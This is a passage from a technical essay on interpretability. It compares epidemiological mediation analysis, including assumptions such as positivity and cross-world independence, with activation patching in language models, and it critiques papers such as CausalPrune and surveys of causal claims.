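| No treatment-induced confounder | Probably fails (heart rhythm) | Fails for almost every component, but the researcher can still compute the patched outcome |
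| Cross-world independence | Untestable | Not needed if each sentence gets its own activation |
| Consistency | Doubtful | Holds for a whole activation, doubtful for a labelled concept |
| Positivity | Holds overall, but some groups are very small | Fails in ordinary runs, and patching supplies the missing combination |
| The sample represents the cases of interest | Doubtful, given the missing records | Depends on the choice of prompts |

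### Setting the prompt and the activation

The circumstances that influence whether a bystander gives CPR have no counterpart in a language model. The researcher picks the prompt, and the prompt and the weights determine every activation and logit. The only randomness comes from sampling the next word, and the researcher can store the random numbers and reuse them.

Patching sets the mediator, which the crossover trials that Robins and Greenland discussed never did. The network also returns to exactly the same starting point before each run. Researchers can therefore observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, which is almost never possible with patients.

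### Both worlds for the same sentence

Cross-world independence let epidemiologists combine averages from different people. Researchers don't need it for a network, as a small example shows. Under the baseline prompt, a head outputs 1 for half of a set of sentences and 0 for the other half. Under the treatment prompt, later layers add 4 times the head's output to the score for the first half of the sentences, but don't use it for the second half.

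Patching each sentence with its own baseline value gives scores of 4 and 0, so the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 2. An experiment that set the head to 0 or 1 at random would give average scores of 0 and 2, respectively. Since the head's baseline value is 1 half the time, the mediation formula would give ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The formula is wrong because it doesn't account for the head being active in the same sentences where later layers use it. This is the same error as in the knee-replacement example.

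The dispute between Pearl and Robins over cross-world quantities therefore matters little in practice here, because Robins objected that no experiment could check these quantities, and experiments on a network can.

However, some patching studies don't keep the sentences paired. McGrath and colleagues, for example, replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the example above, inserting a baseline value from a randomly chosen sentence would give an average of 1, the same as the formula. A random replacement measures an interventional effect, as does the lottery that decides which patients have an early return. This effect is as legitimate as the natural indirect effect, but the two can differ by as much as they do here.

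### Earlier layers as recanting witnesses

In the CPR study, heart rhythm may have been a treatment-induced confounder. Every transformer has many such confounders. If a researcher patches a head in layer 9, the output of layer 5 has already changed with the prompt, and it affects both the head and, through the residual stream, the final layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this makes earlier components recanting witnesses for the patched component. The only clear exceptions are heads in the first layer, because only the prompt's embeddings come before them.

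Avin and colleagues' theorem about recanting witnesses rests on the fact that experiments don't reveal the same individual's values both with and without treatment. In a network, a researcher can record the output of layer 5, the recanting witness here, for the same sentence under both prompts. In the run for Y(1, M(0)), the head's stored output reflects layer 5's output under the baseline, while the rest of the network receives layer 5's output under the treatment.

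So the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from computing the head's effect, but the result also includes the contributions of other components. Suppose a later head B only copies the output of an early component A. The score is A + 3B, and the treatment raises A from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 4. Restoring B in the baseline run gives an indirect effect of 3. Restoring A gives 4, because B then copies the new value. The two effects add up to 7, more than the total of 4, because both include the route from A through B.

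Patching single connections removes this double counting. If A's new value reaches only the output, the score rises by 1. If it reaches only B, the score rises by 3. These two routes don't overlap, and their effects add up to 4. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used on the name-copying circuit works this way.

Measuring effects along individual connections still doesn't resolve interaction. If the score were A + 3B + 2AB, the total effect would be 6, but the two routes would have separate effects of 1 and 3, and the other 2 points would appear only when both routes act together. A connection's effect also doesn't show what the receiving component does with its input. B would still contribute 3 points if it performed a complicated calculation on A's output that happened to return 1.

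The number of possible routes also limits how far researchers can take this. GPT-2 small has a manageable 9,504 possible connections between heads in different layers. But a complete route can pass through any one of 12 heads, or none, in each of 12 layers, which makes about 23 trillion routes even without counting MLPs or token positions. Groups of components raise the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of patching a group equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For the 26 heads of the name-copying circuit, that is about 67 million terms.

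### Why ordinary runs are not enough

The mediation formula relies on positivity, which requires treated cases at every mediator value that occurs without treatment. The Korean registry had such cases, but a network run on a fixed pair of prompts has none. The head always gives the same output on the France prompt, so unless its output on the Italy prompt happens to be identical, only an intervention can combine the France prompt with the head's Italy output.

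Pooling many prompts doesn't help much. Two prompts will practically never produce the same 768 numbers in a head. A single neuron might well take the same value in a sentence about France and another about Italy, but those sentences would differ in other ways that also affect the output. The researcher would have to adjust for these differences, as Cho and Sohn did for age and place, and would lose the main advantage of working with a network.

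Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, met this problem when they estimated indirect effects from ordinary runs, weighting some more than others. They acknowledge that the question determines the activations, so positivity may fail and the weights may become extreme. To reduce the problem, they compressed each question and each set of activations to 25 numbers, which makes different questions more likely to produce similar activations.

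Compression improves positivity but weakens consistency, because the more activations a researcher treats as the same, the less reason there is to expect the later layers to respond to them in the same way.

### The claim in CausalPrune

*CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) makes the opposite claim. It studies models that answer questions about images. These models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a *visual token*. Processing the tokens takes a lot of computation, so the paper presents a way to discard the least important ones. It measures a token's importance by how much the output changes when a neutral "mask" replaces the token, and divides this effect into direct and indirect parts.

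In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues state that the mediation formula needs only observational data, so the effects can be computed from the model's forward pass "without any interventions". This can't be right for the effects they define. The baseline run masks a token by replacing it with an average of many tokens, which is already an intervention. The indirect effect also requires a run in which the token is masked but its later hidden state keeps its unmasked value. For a given image and question, masking the token changes that state, so a researcher has to patch the unmasked value back in.

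Their proof also assumes cross-world independence among cases with the same text. If someone asks "What color is the car?" about many photographs, the rest of each photograph can affect both the hidden state at the car's position and the answer. Holding the question fixed doesn't remove this common influence. Zheng and colleagues argue that holding the text fixed blocks the route through the shared image, but it can't, because they also assume that the text is independent of the image, so the route doesn't pass through the text.

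They also state that the pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to the total effect if cross-world independence holds. That requires zero interaction, regardless of any independence assumption.

These mistakes barely affect how well the method works, because the algorithm never uses the formula. It multiplies gradients to approximate the result of an intervention, much as attribution patching does. When cut to 128 of its 1,296 visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 88.8% of its original performance, compared with 85.2% for the next-best method. Removing the mediation step lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score only from 63.2 to 63.0. The pruning results are good evidence for the gradient score, but they don't show whether ordinary runs can replace patching.

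The paper's motivating example contains a more basic confusion. Given a photograph of a red car on a beach, Zheng and colleagues want to discount the tokens showing the beach, since cars and beaches often appear together in training data. But a model can rely on an association that is spurious in the world. If masking the beach changes the model's answer, the beach is a cause of that answer, even if it is irrelevant to the colour of the car.

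### When topic looks like a confounder

Fotouhi and colleagues raise a similar issue in studying which MLPs are responsible for a model's toxic text. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so an MLP that responds to politics might look like one that produces toxicity.

In one study, two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from a standard collection. GPT-4 labelled about 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers sorted the prompts into three topics by similarity and estimated each MLP's indirect effect with and without adjusting for topic. After the adjustment, the effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. The researchers concluded that toxicity is less localised than it had seemed.

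In their causal diagram, topic affects both the question and the toxicity of the answer. But the model receives only the question, so topic can't influence the answer in any other way once the question's full text is fixed. Topic can confound their analysis because they reduced each question to 25 numbers, which may leave out part of what the question is about. They present the adjustment as a correction to patching studies, but patching a complete prompt doesn't create this problem.

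Their worry does apply to the choice of prompts. If a researcher compares hostile prompts about politics with friendly prompts about cooking, the treatment changes both tone and topic. Every patched run gives a correct effect for that pair, but the researcher will wrongly attribute toxicity to an MLP that only tracks politics. Comparing hostile and friendly prompts on the same topic would avoid this without statistical weighting. Vig and colleagues faced the same problem when they changed "nurse" to "man", which changes the gender and also removes the profession.

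The evidence that topic distorted the original results is also weak. Toxicity rates differed little among the three topics, ranging from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. The direct test would be to switch off the MLPs that Fotouhi and colleagues identified and see whether toxicity falls, but they left that for later work.

### Which prompts, and how many

A patched run gives an exact answer for one pair of prompts. Most studies report an average over many pairs, and that average depends on which pairs they include. In the gender study, for example, the distilled model's effect on Winobias almost vanished when Vig and colleagues included the sentences they had filtered out. The two results differ because they cover different sets of sentences, not because of measurement error.

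Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about sentences they haven't tested, which reintroduces sampling error. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads in the name task, the average drop in the logit difference had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.15 over 1,000 pairs. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between pairs, so a study with 50 pairs would have an interval of about ±0.7.

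Even the narrower interval applies only to new sentences of the same kind. Wang and colleagues' sentences for this task follow only 15 templates, so a thousand of them reveal little about how the result would change with a new template. Joshi and colleagues connect this limitation to *transportability*, the part of causal inference that studies when an effect found in one setting will hold in another. They think interpretability research has largely not adopted its tools.

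Results for whole circuits can vary, as well as those for single effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Miller and others (2024) and Méloux and others (2026), who found that evaluations of circuits varied widely with the ablation method, the kind of prompt and the subset of data. Choosing an ablation method means choosing what to measure, so a larger sample won't settle which one to use. Variation across subsets of data is sampling error, which researchers can estimate by repeating the circuit search on different subsets of their prompts.

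Searching through many components also risks false positives. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had an average effect on some task, separate tests at the usual 5% level would still pick out about seven on average. Joshi and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Méloux and others, *The dead salmons of AI interpretability* (2025), warn that a random structure may score as well as a real one. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish when the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another guards against such false positives.

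### Does patching answer counterfactual questions?

Vig and colleagues hold that a researcher can simply run any counterfactual in a language model. Joshi and colleagues disagree. They accept that patching shows how an intervention changes behaviour over a set of prompts, but consider claims about what would have happened on a single prompt "largely unverifiable" without further supervision.

Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests, an association question is whether an activation predicts refusal. An intervention question is whether changing the activation changes the rate of refusal. A counterfactual question is whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request that it answered, had the activation been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself answer a question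 on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the top rung with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held its value from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Infer from the observed run whatever background factors produced it.
2. Change layer 5.
3. Work out the result with the background factors held fixed.

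They argue that patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a model of how the hidden variables interact.

The first step is the hard one with a patient, because a doctor who sees someone recover after CPR can't observe everything about that person's heart that contributed. In the Eiffel Tower example, the researcher knows the prompt and the weights, and these determine the run completely, so there is nothing left to infer. Running the same model on the same prompt keeps them fixed. The later layers then carry out the third step, so if the patched run gives "Rome", the model would have written "Rome".

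Vig and colleagues are right on this kind of question. Joshi and colleagues are not entirely consistent about it. Their rules for classifying other papers count patching on one specific prompt as a counterfactual method, but they also list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open problem.

Their objection is stronger when a question doesn't specify an activation. For example, "What would the model have written if it had placed the tower in Italy?" could refer to many different changes inside the network. Choosing between them requires a theory of how the network represents location, which patching alone can't provide.

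They also say that whether a component is *necessary* depends on what a researcher holds fixed. For example, removing the name movers reduces performance only slightly if the backup heads can respond, and considerably more if later heads can't. A researcher can verify both counterfactuals by running them, but "necessary" doesn't specify which one is meant.

Uniqueness is even harder to establish. To show that only one set of heads can produce a behaviour, a researcher would have to rule out all the others, and 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Joshi and colleagues put uniqueness on the same rung as counterfactuals about a single prompt, although a researcher can test such a counterfactual in one run and can't feasibly establish uniqueness.

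Joshi and colleagues surveyed 50 papers, comparing the rung of the causal ladder each paper's method reached with the rung its wording implied. They counted words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used wording stronger than the method supported, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The figure falls to 47% if they excuse purely conventional phrases. Language models did the annotation and agreed only moderately, and a cautious "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The survey shows that many papers could mislead a reader who takes their wording literally. It doesn't show that half of the claims are false, and they warn against using it that way.

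### What "identified" means

In epidemiology, an effect is *identified* if researchers can compute it from the available data under stated assumptions. In a network, researchers don't need to argue that the indirect effect of an attention head on a given pair of prompts is identified, because they can measure it.

Joshi and colleagues use "identified" in a more demanding sense, which requires the evidence to support a single explanation rather than a class of explanations that fit equally well. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two proposed circuits can likewise agree on every patch tried so far and still differ on an untried one. In that case, the effects of the patches are identified in the epidemiologist's sense, but the circuit is not identified in Joshi and colleagues' sense.

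Lin and Liu (2026) also address the step from an effect to a mechanism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They argue that papers report good scores on tests such as faithfulness as if these established the mechanism, an objection they summarise as "Validation is not identification." They name three assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel ones, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour. Researchers can compute an indirect effect without these assumptions, but all three matter if they want to call a set of heads the mechanism.

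Their proposal follows the practice of economists, who are expected to say what a causal estimate depends on. A paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy behind that claim. A numbered section would list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited 10 deliberately chosen papers, using a single coder. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. A larger audit of 30 papers, with two coders, also found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

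The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the coders were almost certain to find none in the 30 papers. They also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu acknowledge both limits but still describe the absence of dedicated sections as their robust finding, which only the 10-paper audit really supports.

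One entry in that smaller audit is also questionable, because it lists no test in the name-copying study that could have proved the circuit wrong. In that study, Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that checked the first of Lin and Liu's three assumptions, and they reported that the circuit failed the test in the worst cases.

Lin and Liu recognise that sections on assumptions could turn into boilerplate. For example, a paper could state in one line that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small make that statement false. Readers would learn more from a measurement of how much those heads respond.
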